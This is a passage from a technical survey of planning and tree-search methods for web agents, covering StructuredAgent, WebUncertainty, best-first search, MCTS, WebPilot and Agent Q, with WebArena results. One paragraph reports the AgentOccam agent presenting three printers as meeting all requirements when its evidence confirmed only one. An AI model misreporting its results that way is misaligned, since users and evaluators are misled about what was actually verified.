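Rewriting the plan after every action discards parts that were working. Lobo and colleagues designed StructuredAgent to revise only the part that fails. It stores the plan as a tree with three kinds of node. An AND node succeeds if all its parts succeed, usually in a set order. An OR node succeeds if any one of its alternatives succeeds. An ACTION node is a single browser operation. The program maintains the tree and selects the next node. It calls the model only for limited tasks, such as splitting a goal into parts, scoring alternatives or repairing a failed node.

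One Amazon task asks for three wireless printers under $150 that support AirPrint (Apple's wireless printing system) and borderless 4×6 photo printing. The agent must list the details and add nothing to the cart. The top of the tree could be an AND node with three parts: search for printers, limit the price, then inspect and note three candidates. The price step could be an OR node that offers either the site's price filter, scored 0.9, or a new search that includes "under $150", scored 0.8.

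The program tries the filter first. If the click fails, the program prunes that action, reloads the address saved for the OR node and tries the new search. If that also fails, the model may repair the OR node by adding another alternative, up to a fixed number of revisions. Once it reaches that limit, the program prunes the node, deletes the later parts that depended on it and passes the failure up to the root, where the model can attempt a larger repair.

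An ACTION node succeeds as long as the browser carries out the operation, so a printer page that loads properly but doesn't mention AirPrint needs a different check. Lobo and colleagues found that strictly checking every AND node's goal was too severe in practice, so the program does this only at the root. There the model checks each recommended printer against each stated constraint. If one printer lacks AirPrint, the root fails, and the model can add a step to find a replacement.

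When Lobo and colleagues ran this task, StructuredAgent returned three printers and said that none fully met the requirements. AgentOccam presented three printers as suitable, although the pages it had seen confirmed every feature for only one. The human annotator passed AgentOccam and failed StructuredAgent. An automatic judge that required evidence for each feature failed both.

StructuredAgent completed about 53% of 630 WebArena tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and AgentOccam completed about 46%. StructuredAgent did better on the shop (53% against 38%) and the forum (73% against 60%), but not on the map or GitLab. Lobo and colleagues attribute this to the more complex workflows on the shop and forum. Their results on 255 harder tasks from WebArena Verified don't fit that explanation well. StructuredAgent completed 35.7% of those tasks and AgentOccam 27.8%, but most of the gain came from GitLab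 and little from the shop. Neither agent completed any of the 48 tasks that span several sites.

The shopping results depend heavily on who judges them. On average across three automatic judges, StructuredAgent's completion rate on 100 Amazon tasks was 54.7% and AgentOccam's was 44.7%. On the 60 hardest of these tasks, the human annotator passed StructuredAgent on 56.7% and AgentOccam on 55.0%, a difference of one task. The printer example suggests that the annotator sometimes missed unmet constraints, so neither comparison shows reliably how large the gain is.

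Repair accounted for most of the improvement. Lobo and colleagues tested the agent with and without repair and OR nodes on the hard shopping tasks, using the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5. With Gemini as the judge, the full agent completed 38.3% of tasks, compared with 35.0% for repair alone, 13.3% for OR nodes alone, and 16.7% for neither. The trees contained fewer than one OR node on average, so the agent rarely used the alternatives that are much of the design's appeal. Repair also kept the agent working much longer, with 43 browser actions per task in the full version against 12 with neither feature. Some of the benefit may come from not giving up early, a common failure of the step-by-step agents.

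StructuredAgent also needs a model that can break tasks down well. With Kimi-K2, an open model, it scored 40.1% on 281 WebArena tasks, and AgentOccam scored 39.9%.

### WebUncertainty: choosing how far to plan

Zhang and colleagues argue that no single planning style suits every page. In their Amazon example, an agent that plans only the next step may focus on the highest-rated book on the current page and forget to filter the whole catalogue by rating.

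WebUncertainty, an agent by Zhang and colleagues, chooses between explicit and implicit planning each time it plans. A model reads the instruction, the page and the history, lists what remains to be done, and gives an uncertainty score u between 0 and 1. A high score means that the page is unfamiliar and the remaining work is complex. If u is at or below a threshold δ, the planner uses explicit planning, breaking down all the remaining work and handing over the first subgoal. If u is above δ, it uses implicit planning and names only the next subgoal. The agent commits to one subgoal at a time in both modes, so even explicit planning does not produce a fixed plan.

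With GPT-4 Turbo, WebUncertainty completed 46.9% of WebArena tasks, against 43.1% for AgentOccam. The planner can't take all the credit, because the agent also uses Monte Carlo tree search to choose the actions within each subgoal. Zhang and colleagues isolated the planning choice in a separate test with the model Qwen-Max:

| Planning mode | WebArena (812 tasks) | Live sites (129 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
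| Always explicit | 39.2% | 56.6% |
| Always implicit | 38.2% | 58.1% |
| Chosen by uncertainty | 40.1% | 63.6% |

Switching between modes added only 0.9 points to the better single mode's score on WebArena, but 5.5 points, or seven tasks, on the live sites. The live-site score of 63.6% comes from δ = 0.4, the best of six values that Zhang and colleagues tried on those same 129 tasks, so the gain on new tasks would probably be smaller.

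### Committing early or late

In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers on agents for long tasks, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) describe a trade-off common to all these designs. An agent that commits to a plan early acts coherently, but unexpected events can derail it. An agent that commits later adapts better, but it uses more computation and can lose track of the task. They argue that the right balance depends mostly on how predictable the environment is.

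Replanning and tree updates add model calls. For a task of 15 actions, an agent with a fixed plan would make 16 calls, one for planning and 15 for actions. Plan-and-Act would make 30, because it calls both the planner and the executor for every action. StructuredAgent needs about three calls per browser action (to choose it, summarise the result and update the tree), or roughly 45 before any repairs or completion checks. Erdogan and colleagues acknowledge that replanning after every action is slow, and they suggest letting the executor decide when it needs a new plan.

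Some evidence for that compromise comes from outside the web. Chen and colleagues studied agents that call software tools on well-defined data tasks. Agents that wrote a full plan and revised it only when necessary were as accurate as agents that reasoned afresh at every step, and they used a half to a third as many tokens. Websites are less predictable than such tools, and a mistake like the missing "Foot" setting gives the agent no signal that its plan needs revising.

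Chen and colleagues consider it an open question whether predictability decides which planning style works best. In Zhang and colleagues' ablation, one of the few direct comparisons on websites, explicit planning did slightly better on the stable sandbox and implicit planning did slightly better on the changing live sites. This fits the idea, but the differences were about eight tasks out of 812 and two out of 129, far too small to confirm it.

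Replanning after each action also comes too late for irreversible actions, because the planner detects a mistaken order only after the agent has placed it. StructuredAgent can return to an earlier page by reloading its URL, but that doesn't cancel a purchase. Lobo and colleagues recommend that agents on live sites ask a person to confirm irreversible actions.

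## Best-first tree search on a resettable copy of the site

A plan describes pages the agent hasn't seen yet, however often the model revises it. In 2024, Koh and colleagues instead had a program try several actions in a sandbox and look at the resulting pages before choosing a route. The method requires no further training of the base model. The final version of their tree-search paper came out in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025.

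### How one search runs

A search starts from the agent's current page. The program keeps a frontier, sorted so that the highest score comes out first, and a record of the best state so far. At the start, the only option is the current state. The program then repeats five steps:

1. It takes the top state from the frontier and brings the browser to it.
2. The value function scores the state, and the program counts it against the search budget *c*. If the score is the highest so far, the program records this state as the best.
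3. The search ends if the score has reached a threshold θ or the count has reached *c*.
4. If the state is within the depth limit *d*, the program samples 20 replies from the base model, each with some reasoning and one proposed action. It counts how often each action appears and keeps the *b* most frequent, where *b* is the branching factor.
5. It executes each of these actions and puts the resulting states in the frontier, each with the score of the state it came from.

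When the search ends, the agent goes to the best state found and commits to the actions that lead there. The program then empties the frontier and can start a new search from that state. The agent can therefore back out of a bad branch during a search, but committing discards the other branches. Koh and colleagues set *d* = 5, *b* = 5 and *c* = 20, and ended each attempt after five committed actions.

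Koh and colleagues rank each new state by its parent's score because scoring every new state immediately would require more backtracking, which is slow. The five children of a page therefore enter the frontier tied, and the search can't distinguish good ones from bad ones until it visits them.

The sampling in step 4 also limits the search. If the 20 replies contain only two different actions, the page has two branches, even if *b* is larger.

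Koh and colleagues describe the method as loosely inspired by A\*, a classic shortest-path algorithm that ranks each option by the distance already covered plus an estimate of the distance left. Their search ranks options only by how promising they look, so it doesn't penalize long routes until they reach the depth limit.

### Twenty judgments for every page

The value function is a prompt to a model that can process images, GPT-4o in the main experiments. The prompt contains the instruction, the most recent screenshots (up to *d* of them), the agent's actions, the current address and any answer the agent has given. The model writes out its reasoning, then outputs whether the attempt has succeeded and, if not, whether it is on the right track. Success counts as 1, failure on the right track as 0.5, and any other failure as 0. The program samples 20 such judgments and averages them:

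v = (number of "success" judgments + 0.5 × number of "on the right track" judgments) / 20

The average loses some information, because a page gets 0.5 if it is judged promising all 20 times and also if it is judged finished ten times and hopeless ten times.

The value function's prompt sets different standards for three kinds of task. If the user wants to reach a page, the last screenshot and address must match the request. If the user wants something changed, the agent must have saved the change, so typing a review without posting it counts as a failure. If the user wants information, the agent must have stopped with the correct answer. Until the agent gives that answer, even a page that displays it should score no more than 0.5, so the value function has little room to rank that page above one that only leads towards it.

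Koh and colleagues adapted the prompt from *Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a study of models that judge whether an agent has completed its task. Pan and colleagues usually supplied only the last screenshot, because earlier ones hadn't helped in their preliminary tests. Koh and colleagues added the earlier screenshots because some instructions refer to something on a previous page, such as the second item in the second row of a list. They also wrote stricter criteria for success, since a search scores many more states than an evaluation of only finished attempts.

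The value function doesn't have to be perfect. Koh and colleagues describe a task on a shop's administration pages in which the search used up its budget without finding a state scored 1.0. The agent committed to the best state it had found, which scored 0.68, and succeeded. If the threshold is 1.0, as this example suggests, a search can end early only when all 20 judgments are that the task is finished. Even if each judgment independently had a 95% chance of being right about a finished task, all 20 would be right only 36% of the time, so many searches would probably use their whole budget.

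### Going back by starting again

In Koh and colleagues' search, each entry in the frontier is a list of actions that begins at the task's first page. To visit a state, the program resets the browser to that page and performs the whole list again. It doesn't rely on the browser's back button, because that can lose part of the page's state.

Replay works because the sandbox is deterministic, but it is slow because each visit repeats the whole route, including actions the agent committed to before the current search began. If the agent has committed to two actions, visiting a state three steps into the new search takes five actions. Live sites can't be reset this way, so the later agent WebRollback lets the model decide when to go back.

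Koh and colleagues say that replay recovers scroll positions and typed text, and that the starting point is often a site's home page. They don't mention restoring the shop's database between branches, so changes on the server may carry over from one branch to the next.

### The canned-fruit task by hand

The following search uses invented pages and scores for the canned-fruit task, in which the agent must add two different kinds of canned fruit from the same brand to a comparison list. The search is limited to two actions per page, three steps of depth and ten states, and it stops at a score of 0.9. The agent starts on the shop's canned-fruit page.

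| Turn | State taken from the frontier | Score inherited | Own score | States added to the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Canned-fruit page | none | 0.40 | Peaches on the list; the peaches' own page |
| 2 | Peaches on the list | 0.40 | 0.50 | Home page; search results for the brand |
| 3 | Home page | 0.50 | 0.30 | Special offers; grocery category |
| 4 | Search results for the brand | 0.50 | 0.55 | Larger can of peaches also on the list; pears also on the list |
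| 5 | Larger can of peaches also on the list | 0.55 | 0.45 | None (depth limit) |
| 6 | Pears also on the list | 0.55 | 0.95 | None (search ends) |

On turn 2, the state with peaches on the list and the peaches' own page had the same inherited score of 0.40. The search took the state with peaches on the list because the program had added it first.

On turn 3, the search went to the home page, the same mistake GPT-4o made without search. The home page had inherited a score of 0.50 from its parent, so the search could identify it as a poor choice only by visiting it. The home page's two children then entered the frontier at 0.30, below the brand's search results at 0.50, so the search visited those results next.

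On turn 5, the agent added a second can from the right brand, but it contained peaches again, so the value function lowered the state's score to 0.45. If the value function had failed to account for the word "different" and scored this state 0.95, the search would have ended and the agent would have committed to a wrong result.

The agent commits to three actions: add the peaches, search for the brand and add the pears. To find them, the program scored six states and proposed actions from four of them, using 20 model outputs each time, for a total of 6 × 20 + 4 × 20 = 200. Replaying the route to each state after the first took 1 + 2 + 2 + 3 + 3 = 11 browser actions. In the real run that Koh and colleagues show, the three successful actions are numbered 1, 6 and 9 in the search tree.

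If the shop stores the comparison list on its server and a reset doesn't clear it, the larger can of peaches from turn 5 would still be on the list when the agent added the pears, and the list would contain three products instead of two. Placing an order while exploring a branch would be worse, and later designs such as *WebOperator* (2025) treat irreversible actions separately.

### Results with the models of 2024

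Koh and colleagues ran the search on the full VisualWebArena and WebArena test sets. Agents with and without search could take at most five actions. The models are now well out of date, so their scores are more useful as evidence about search than as a measure of what web agents can do.

| Benchmark | Base model | Model that scores pages | Without search | With search | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
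| VisualWebArena | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 18.9% | 26.4% | 7.5 |
| VisualWebArena | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini | 9.1% | 14.4% | 5.3 |
| VisualWebArena | Llama-3-70B | GPT-4o | 7.6% | 16.7% | 9.1 |
| VisualWebArena | Llama-3-70B | LLaVA-1.6-34B | 7.6% | 13.5% | 5.9 |
| WebArena | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 15.0% | 19.2% | 4.2 |
| WebArena | Llama-3-70B | GPT-4o | 7.6% | 10.1% | 2.5 |

With search, the GPT-4o agent solved about 68 more tasks on VisualWebArena and about 34 more on WebArena. With search and five actions, it also scored higher on VisualWebArena than the same model did with 30 actions and no search (19.8%).

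With tree search, Llama-3-70B, an open model from Meta, more than doubled its score on VisualWebArena when GPT-4o rated its pages. The gain fell from 9.1 points to 5.9 when the open model LLaVA rated them instead, so some of the improvement came from using a stronger model than Llama to rate the pages.

Search helped less on WebArena for both base models. Koh and colleagues suggest this is because the value function works mainly from screenshots, while much of the important information on WebArena is text. They propose adding each page's accessibility tree to the value function's prompt, at a higher cost. The gains also varied by site. On VisualWebArena, GPT-4o gained 9.0 points on the shop, 8.1 on the classifieds site and 3.4 on the forum.

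Koh and colleagues found the largest relative gain on tasks of medium length:

| Actions a person needs | Without search | With search | Gain in points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | 34.2% | 42.3% | 8.1 | 24% |
| 4 to 9 | 12.7% | 22.2% | 9.5 | 75% |
| 10 or more | 10.2% | 14.9% | 4.7 | 47% |

They attribute the 75% to the search depth of five, which suits medium tasks, and argue that short tasks need little planning. But short tasks gained almost as much as medium ones in percentage points, so search must help with something other than long-range planning, most likely avoiding a bad choice at a single step. Long tasks gained least, as expected when the agent can commit to only five actions.

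### Which settings mattered

Koh and colleagues tested variations of the search on 200 VisualWebArena tasks. On this subset, the GPT-4o agent completed 24.5% of tasks without search and 37.0% with the full version. That 12.5-point gain is well above the 7.5 points on the whole benchmark, so these tests are more useful for ranking the settings than for estimating how much search adds. Each score also has a standard error of about three points.

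They varied depth and branching factor while keeping the budget at 20 states:

| Search depth | Three actions per state | Five actions per state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.0% | 32.0% |
| 2 | 31.5% | 35.0% |
| 3 | not reported | 35.5% |
| 5 | not reported | 37.0% |

Most of the gain came from looking one step ahead. Trying five actions and comparing the resulting pages raised the score by 7.5 points. Extending the depth from one to two added 3.0 points, and going from two to five added only 2.0, or four tasks. At depth one, searching with only three candidate actions was barely better than not searching, which suggests that the useful action was often the fourth or fifth most frequent in the model's replies.

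Koh and colleagues conclude that a search has to grow in both depth and breadth to do well. Their results support this for the first two steps. Beyond two steps, a budget of 20 states is probably too small for extra depth to help much, because even a full two-step tree has 30 states below its root.

Increasing the search budget also brings diminishing returns. With five states per search, the agent completed 32.0% of the tasks, and with 20 states it completed 37.0%. On average, the first five states added 1.5 points each, and the next 15 added a third of a point each. Koh and colleagues expected larger budgets to bring further gains, but they didn't test more than 20 states.

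More search doesn't always help. In *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs*, Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues studied a tree search modelled on the game-playing program AlphaZero. Its accuracy fell as the search budget rose, both on school maths problems and on Game24, a puzzle about combining numbers to make 24. To correct this, they changed how the search samples and selects branches. Their tasks didn't involve websites, but the finding is a reason not to extrapolate Koh and colleagues' curve beyond the range that curve covers.

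Koh and colleagues also tested a simpler alternative, re-ranking whole trajectories. The agent makes several complete attempts, the value function scores them, and the program keeps the best. Re-ranking completed about 30% of the tasks, roughly midway between no search and full search. It needs no frontier and no backtracking within an attempt. But each attempt must run to the end before the program can judge it, and the program can't reuse the good part of a bad attempt. In the canned-fruit task, a re-ranker would have to find the first can again on every attempt.

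### What one search costs

At the full settings, the value function scores up to 20 states with 20 outputs each, for a total of 400 outputs. The program also samples 20 replies from each state it expands. It stops after scoring the twentieth state, so it expands at most 19 states and samples at most 380 replies. A single search can therefore take up to 780 outputs.

If each search moves the agent forward by only one action, the agent needs a new search for every action. Five searches of this size produce 3,900 outputs, compared with five from a step-by-step agent that samples one reply per action. This is the worst case, since a search can end early or commit to several actions at once.

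Koh and colleagues say search takes up to 20 times as many model calls. They count one call per expanded state, whereas the figure of 800 counts every sampled output. The true overhead probably lies between the two ratios, because a model can produce 20 outputs from one reading of the prompt. Koh and colleagues also estimate that proposing actions takes about twice as much compute as scoring a page, because the action prompt includes worked examples and a longer description of the page. On that estimate, proposing actions uses about two thirds of the compute for a full search.

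A shallower search takes much less compute. With a depth of one and five actions per state, a search scores at most six states and proposes actions from one, which takes up to 140 model outputs. On the 200-task subset, it gained 7.5 points, compared with 12.5 for the full search.

With the same number of model outputs as one full search, a program could instead make and judge about 31 complete attempts of five actions each, at 25 outputs per attempt. Re-ranking that many attempts is the fairest comparison for tree search.

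Browser operations also slow the search. A search that takes 20 states from the frontier needs about 20 resets, each followed by a replay of the actions that lead to the chosen state. These replays get longer as the search goes deeper. Koh and colleagues warn that trajectories take significantly longer with search. Agents such as WebDreamer aim to avoid these resets and replays by predicting the next page instead of visiting it.

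### How good the judge has to be

The value function has a large effect on the results. Koh and colleagues tested several value functions on the same 200 tasks, keeping GPT-4o as the base model.

| Value function | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None (no search) | 24.5% |
| GPT-4o, one judgment | 28.5% |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B, 20 judgments | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o, 5 judgments | 32.5% |
| GPT-4o, 20 judgments | 37.0% |
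| The benchmark's own checker | 43.5% |

With a single judgment per page, search gained only four points, or eight tasks, which is close to the noise level. Averaging 20 judgments tripled the gain, which Koh and colleagues attribute to less noisy scores. Averaging also makes the scores finer-grained. A single judgment can only be 0, 0.5 or 1, so many states in the frontier would tie.

The last row uses the benchmark's checker, which is unavailable outside a test. It recognises a completed task perfectly but gives every unfinished state a 0, so it can't guide the search. Even so, the agent completed 43.5% of the tasks. On most of the others, the few states the search could visit probably didn't include a successful one. To complete those tasks, the agent would have needed better proposals, a larger tree or better guidance on unfinished pages, because the checker already recognises finished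 tasks perfectly.

GPT-4o with 20 judgments achieved about two thirds of the gain possible with the checker. This looks more favourable to search than the results Chen, White and colleagues (2024) reported in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*. They used a small open model, CodeLlama-13B, to write database queries and short Python programs for school maths problems. They compared tree search, which builds each program piece by piece, with re-ranking complete programs. To control the judge's quality, they simulated one that knew the right answer but inverted its score at a chosen rate.

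Tree search did worse than re-ranking on all three datasets when the judge was right 80% of the time or less. At 90%, tree search improved sharply and outperformed re-ranking. It also took at least 10 to 20 times as long, mainly because it had to complete each partial program before scoring it.

Chen and colleagues then measured how often real models scored a correct program above a wrong one. GPT-4 Turbo did so in about 76% of pairs on both database datasets and in 94% on the maths problems. GPT-3.5 Turbo did so in 67% and 64% of pairs on the database datasets, which rose to 90% and 89% when it was also given whether each query ran and what it returned.

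Even then, tree search was only about as accurate as re-ranking. It answered 66.0% of the questions in one database set correctly, against 67.0% for re-ranking, and 22.7% of those in the harder set, against 22.3%. On the harder set, tree search took 263 seconds per question and re-ranking took 18. Tree search clearly beat re-ranking on a database set only with a perfect judge, by 76.2% to 71.0% on the easier set.

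Chen and colleagues also looked at questions that re-ranking answered correctly but tree search did not. In at least half of these questions on each dataset, the judge had scored a wrong program above a right one. A wrong partial program with a high score is especially harmful because the search keeps building on it and hardly explores anything else.

The web results point in the same direction. With one judgment per page, search scored 28.5%, no better than re-ranking, which scored about 30%. With 20 judgments per page, search scored 37.0%, about seven points above re-ranking. In both settings, whether search is worthwhile depends on the judge.

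It is harder to say whether the 90% threshold also applies to websites, because Koh and colleagues report how well the agent did with each judge, not how often each judge was right. The nearest figures come from Pan and colleagues, who found that GPT-4V agreed with WebArena's checker on 80.6% of a GPT-4 agent's attempts. A version in which GPT-4 read written descriptions of the screenshots agreed on 82.1%. These rates are weak evidence that the judges come close to the threshold, because the agent succeeded on only 15.6% of the tasks, so a judge that rejected every attempt would have been right about 84% of the time.

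Precision and recall are more informative for such lopsided data. *AgentRewardBench* (2025) tested automatic judges on web agents' attempts. When GPT-4o judged a GPT-4o agent's WebArena attempts, 69.9% of those it marked as successful were successful (precision), and it recognised 89.9% of the true successes (recall). Xue and colleagues tested their WebJudge on 1,302 attempts from the same collection and found a precision of 73.7% with GPT-4o and 82.0% with the later model o4-mini.

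*Agent-RewardBench* (Men, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a separate project with a similar name, tested judges much as Chen and colleagues had, by asking them to choose the better of two candidate answers. GPT-4o chose correctly in 75.1% of the pairs about planning on websites. That figure may understate its ability because the researchers had removed easy pairs.

They also reran the tree search on 100 VisualWebArena tasks with five different models as the value function. The search's success rate had a correlation of 0.981 with the models' accuracy on their test. Five models is a small sample, but the result supports the view that a more accurate value function makes the search more successful.

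GPT-4o's accuracy was not near 90% in any of these tests, yet it was good enough for search to help. One reason may be that tree search on a website scores the page that an action actually produced. Chen and colleagues found that similar evidence, the result of running a query, raised their judges' accuracy by about 20 to 30 points on database tasks. Another possible reason is that the search averaged 20 GPT-4o judgments, which is probably more accurate than the single judgments used in most of these tests. Finally, the step-by-step agent failed three quarters of the 200 tasks, so search had a lot of room to improve.

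The threshold also depends on the search method. *Backtracking with Linear-in-Depth Search-Space Growth* (2026) describes a tree search for reasoning tasks that deletes heavily explored beginnings of solutions after each complete attempt. This pushes the search towards different plans, and should also reduce the harm from a wrong partial solution with a high score. When the base model's own checks replaced a specialised judge, every method lost a lot of accuracy, but this tree search still had the best average and came first on three of four tasks.

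A search gives a judge many chances to be wrong. Suppose a judge has a 5% chance of wrongly giving each unfinished page a top score, independently of the others. A search that scores 19 unfinished pages would then have a 62% chance of at least one false success. A re-ranker with two failed attempts to reject would have about a 10% chance.

The most harmful kind of mistake also differs between methods. Pan and colleagues used their judge to decide whether an agent should retry a whole task, and found that wrong "failure" verdicts did more damage than wrong "success" verdicts, because a needless second attempt nearly always spoiled a task the agent had already completed. In a tree search, scoring a page too high is worse than scoring it too low, because a top score for a wrong page can end the search immediately, while the search can still choose an undervalued page if nothing else scores higher.

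Koh and colleagues saw the gap between 37.0% and 43.5% as a reason to train better value functions. *Web-Shepherd* (2025) takes up that idea by training small models, of three to eight billion parameters, to score individual steps of web tasks. It also introduces a test of 776 task instances, 707 from Mind2Web and 69 from WebArena. One measure in the test is how often the model scores the preferred action highest among five candidates, which is close to the choice a tree search makes at every page.

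## Monte Carlo tree search: LATS, WebPilot and Agent Q

The best-first search of Koh and colleagues scores each state only once, so a page that looks promising keeps its high score even if every page behind it is useless. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) keeps a running average score for each state and updates it with results from further down the branch. It also gives extra weight to states it has rarely visited.

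### How the search chooses where to look

An MCTS program starts with a tree that contains only the current state, called the root. It then repeats four phases until its budget runs out:

1. Selection: the program walks down the tree from the root, taking the child with the highest selection score at each level, until it reaches a state with no children.
2. Expansion: the base model proposes several actions from that state, and the program adds the resulting states to the tree.
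3. Evaluation: the program estimates how good a new state is.
4. Backpropagation: the program updates the average value and the visit count of every state on the path back to the root.

"Monte Carlo" refers to random sampling. Classical Monte Carlo tree search evaluates a position by playing random moves to the end of the game and recording the result. Random clicks on a website would almost never complete a task, so web agents instead score the state with a model, let the base model continue until the task ends, or do both.

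The usual selection score is UCT, short for "upper confidence bounds applied to trees":

UCT(s) = V(s) + w √(ln N(p) / N(s))

V(s) is the average value of state s, N(s) is the number of visits to s, N(p) is the number of visits to its parent p, and w sets how much the search explores. The second term is a bonus that shrinks each time the search visits s and grows slowly when it visits other children of p.

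Suppose the search has passed through the blanket shop's category page ten times, with w = 1 and the invented values below.

| Action from the category page | Visits | Average value | Bonus | Selection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort by price | 6 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 1.22 |
| Open the first red blanket | 3 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 1.38 |
| Use the search box | 1 | 0.30 | 1.52 | 1.82 |

MCTS picks the search box, which has the worst average, because that action has been tried only once. If the new visit produces a value of 0.10, the search box's average falls to 0.20 over two visits and its selection score falls to 1.29. MCTS then picks the first red blanket, which scores 1.39. With w = 0.2, it would have chosen to sort by price at the start, because sorting would have scored 0.72 against 0.68 and 0.60 for the other two actions. When the budget runs out, the agent takes the action with either the most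 visits or the highest value. *ExACT* (2024), which also applies MCTS to web agents, describes these as the two usual rules.

Unlike best-first search, MCTS can correct a wrong first score. The exploration bonus eventually leads the search back to a state that scored too low, and poor results from later states lower the average of one that scored too high. But both corrections take repeated visits. In a tree of ten states, most have been visited only once, so their average is a single judgment, much as in best-first search.

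### LATS: the first version for language-model agents

An earlier method, RAP, used MCTS for reasoning problems, with the language model predicting the result of each step. *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2023) replaced the predictions with real actions and observations. Its method, LATS, tries several actions from a state and scores each result by combining the model's own rating with a measure of how consistently the model proposes the same action. It continues from the best result until the task ends. After a failure, the model writes a short reflection on what went wrong, and the program adds it to later prompts.

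LATS was tested with GPT-3.5 on 50 instructions from WebShop, the simulated shop used to test ReAct. A single ReAct attempt bought a fully suitable product for 28.0% of the instructions, and taking the best of 30 ReAct attempts raised this to 32.0%. LATS with 30 attempts reached 38.0%, a lead of only three instructions over the best of 30. Its lead was larger on the average share of requested attributes that the product matched, which was 75.9% for LATS and 59.1% for the best of 30.

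The simulator also reported whether each purchase was right, which a real shop wouldn't do, and the search stopped at the first correct one. A test on 100 multi-step questions about Wikipedia gives better evidence that the tree itself matters. Replacing the selection and backpropagation phases with a depth-first search cut accuracy from 63% to 42%.

### WebPilot: a small search for each subtask

WebArena's sites are much harder to search than WebShop. *WebPilot* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, AAAI 2025) explains that classical MCTS struggles on them because there are many possible actions, the pages change, and the agent has incomplete information, since it can't know what a control does until it uses it.

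WebPilot deals with the number of actions by splitting the task into subtasks and running a separate search for each. A prompted model called the Planner lists the subtasks, guided by a few example plans. For a GitLab task that involves inviting David to a project and reporting his email address, the list includes opening the project, opening its "Members" page and extracting the address.

After each subtask, another prompted model, the Controller, checks whether the actions and the resulting page meet the subtask's goal. If they don't, it writes a reflection on the failed attempt, and the program runs the subtask again with the reflection in the prompt. The plan can also change once the agent has seen more of the site. In one task about merge requests (proposed code changes) assigned to the user, the agent found a direct route during the first subtask, so the Controller could mark the remaining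 subtasks as done.

Within a subtask, WebPilot tries one action at a time instead of opening several branches at once. After each action, a model compares the old page with the new one and writes two notes. One is for planning the next step and might record that the page has a "Members" link. The other is for choosing alternative actions from the earlier page and might record that "Settings" shows nothing about members and isn't worth clicking again. WebPilot handles incomplete information mainly through these notes, which record what each control did. On one page, the project's name appeared both as plain text and as a link. Clicking the text did nothing, and the note about this helped the search find the link.

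Another model call scores the action's effect and how promising the new page is, each from 0 to 10. Scores of 8 and 9 give the state a value of 8.5. If the subtask isn't finished, the program tries one more step ahead and records what it learned.

WebPilot also changes both of the search's formulas. Its exploration bonus for taking action a in state s is:

U(s, a) = w √(Σ N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a))

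The sum covers visits to all actions from s. Under UCT, an untried action has an infinite bonus because its visit count is zero, so the search must try every option once before going deeper. Adding 1 to the denominator makes the bonus finite. With WebPilot's w of 5 and one earlier visit, an untried action gets a bonus of 5. If the first action scored 8.5, its total is 8.5 + 2.5 = 11, and the search can continue down that path without trying the others.

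During backpropagation, WebPilot passes upward the maximum value among a state's children instead of the average. One good route is enough to complete a web task, so bad alternatives shouldn't lower the value of the page they start from. However, a mistakenly high score also persists, whereas averaging would gradually dilute it.

### Checking the 93% gain

With GPT-4o, WebPilot completed 37.2% of WebArena tasks, compared with 19.2% for Koh and colleagues' tree search. Zhang, Ma and colleagues report this difference of 18 percentage points, or about 146 tasks, as a relative gain of 93%.

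Both agents used the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, ran all 812 tasks and read pages as text. But Koh and colleagues' agent used a plain prompt and could commit to only five actions per task, while WebPilot had a Planner with worked examples and could explore up to ten states for every subtask. The comparison is therefore between two agents that differ in much more than the search algorithm.

The breakdown by site also suggests that other parts of the design matter.

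| Site | Best-first tree search | WebPilot | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop administration | 16.5% | 24.7% | 8.2 |
| Map | 25.8% | 33.9% | 8.1 |
| Shop | 28.1% | 36.9% | 8.8 |
| GitLab | 13.3% | 39.4% | 26.1 |
| Forum | 10.5% | 65.1% | 54.6 |

Most of the advantage comes from the forum and GitLab, and the gain on the other three sites is about eight points. SteP, which uses written instructions and no search, completed 59.4% of the forum tasks, so an agent can do well there without search. WebPilot led SteP by 3.7 points overall, but the two agents used different models. Zhang, Ma and colleagues list SteP's 33.5% among the GPT-4o results, although Sodhi and colleagues obtained it with GPT-4 Turbo.

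WebPilot's ablation tests don't include a version without the search. The researchers removed one component at a time and tested the agent on 100 tasks that the full version had already completed, half of them requests for information and half requests to do something on a site. Without the Planner, the agent completed 48% of the first group and 24% of the second. Without the notes for alternative actions, it completed 72% and 60%. The full agent's score is 100% because of how the tasks were chosen, but it would probably fail some of them by chance on a rerun, so the losses look larger than they are. Removing the Planner still lowered the completion rate far more than removing any other component.

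On MiniWoB++, a set of small simulated tasks such as pressing buttons and filling in forms, WebPilot completed 95.6% and SteP 96.0%. These tasks need so few actions that there is little to search.

In *Plan-MCTS*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) extended WebPilot's division into subtasks by searching over the plans themselves. Each branch of their tree is a subplan, such as filtering results by price, and a separate model carries it out. The reward is a score for progress towards the whole goal, or 0 if the subplan fails. If a subplan fails, another model rewrites it before the search drops the branch. With GPT-4o, Plan-MCTS completed 39.2% of WebArena tasks, two percentage points more than WebPilot. It did better on the shop and its administration pages but worse on the forum, GitLab and the map, so the evidence for searching over plans is mixed. AgentOccam with a judge, which doesn't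 search, scored higher than both.

### Agent Q: training on the branches

LATS and WebPilot discard the tree when a task ends, so the base model learns nothing from it. *Agent Q* (Putta, Mills and colleagues, 2024) uses the tree as training data.

At each page, the base model proposes several actions, and a second copy of the model, the critic, ranks them by repeatedly picking the best one left. The program chooses an action with a version of UCT, and the agent continues until the task ends in success (1) or failure (0). Backpropagation averages these results. Each action then has two scores, an average from the attempts that went through it and a score based on the critic's ranking. The program combines them:

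Q(h, a) = α × (average result) + (1 − α) × (critic's score)

Here h is the agent's history, including the current page, and α sets the balance. When the Q values of two actions from the same page differ by more than a threshold, the program saves the actions as a pair and marks the better one as preferred.

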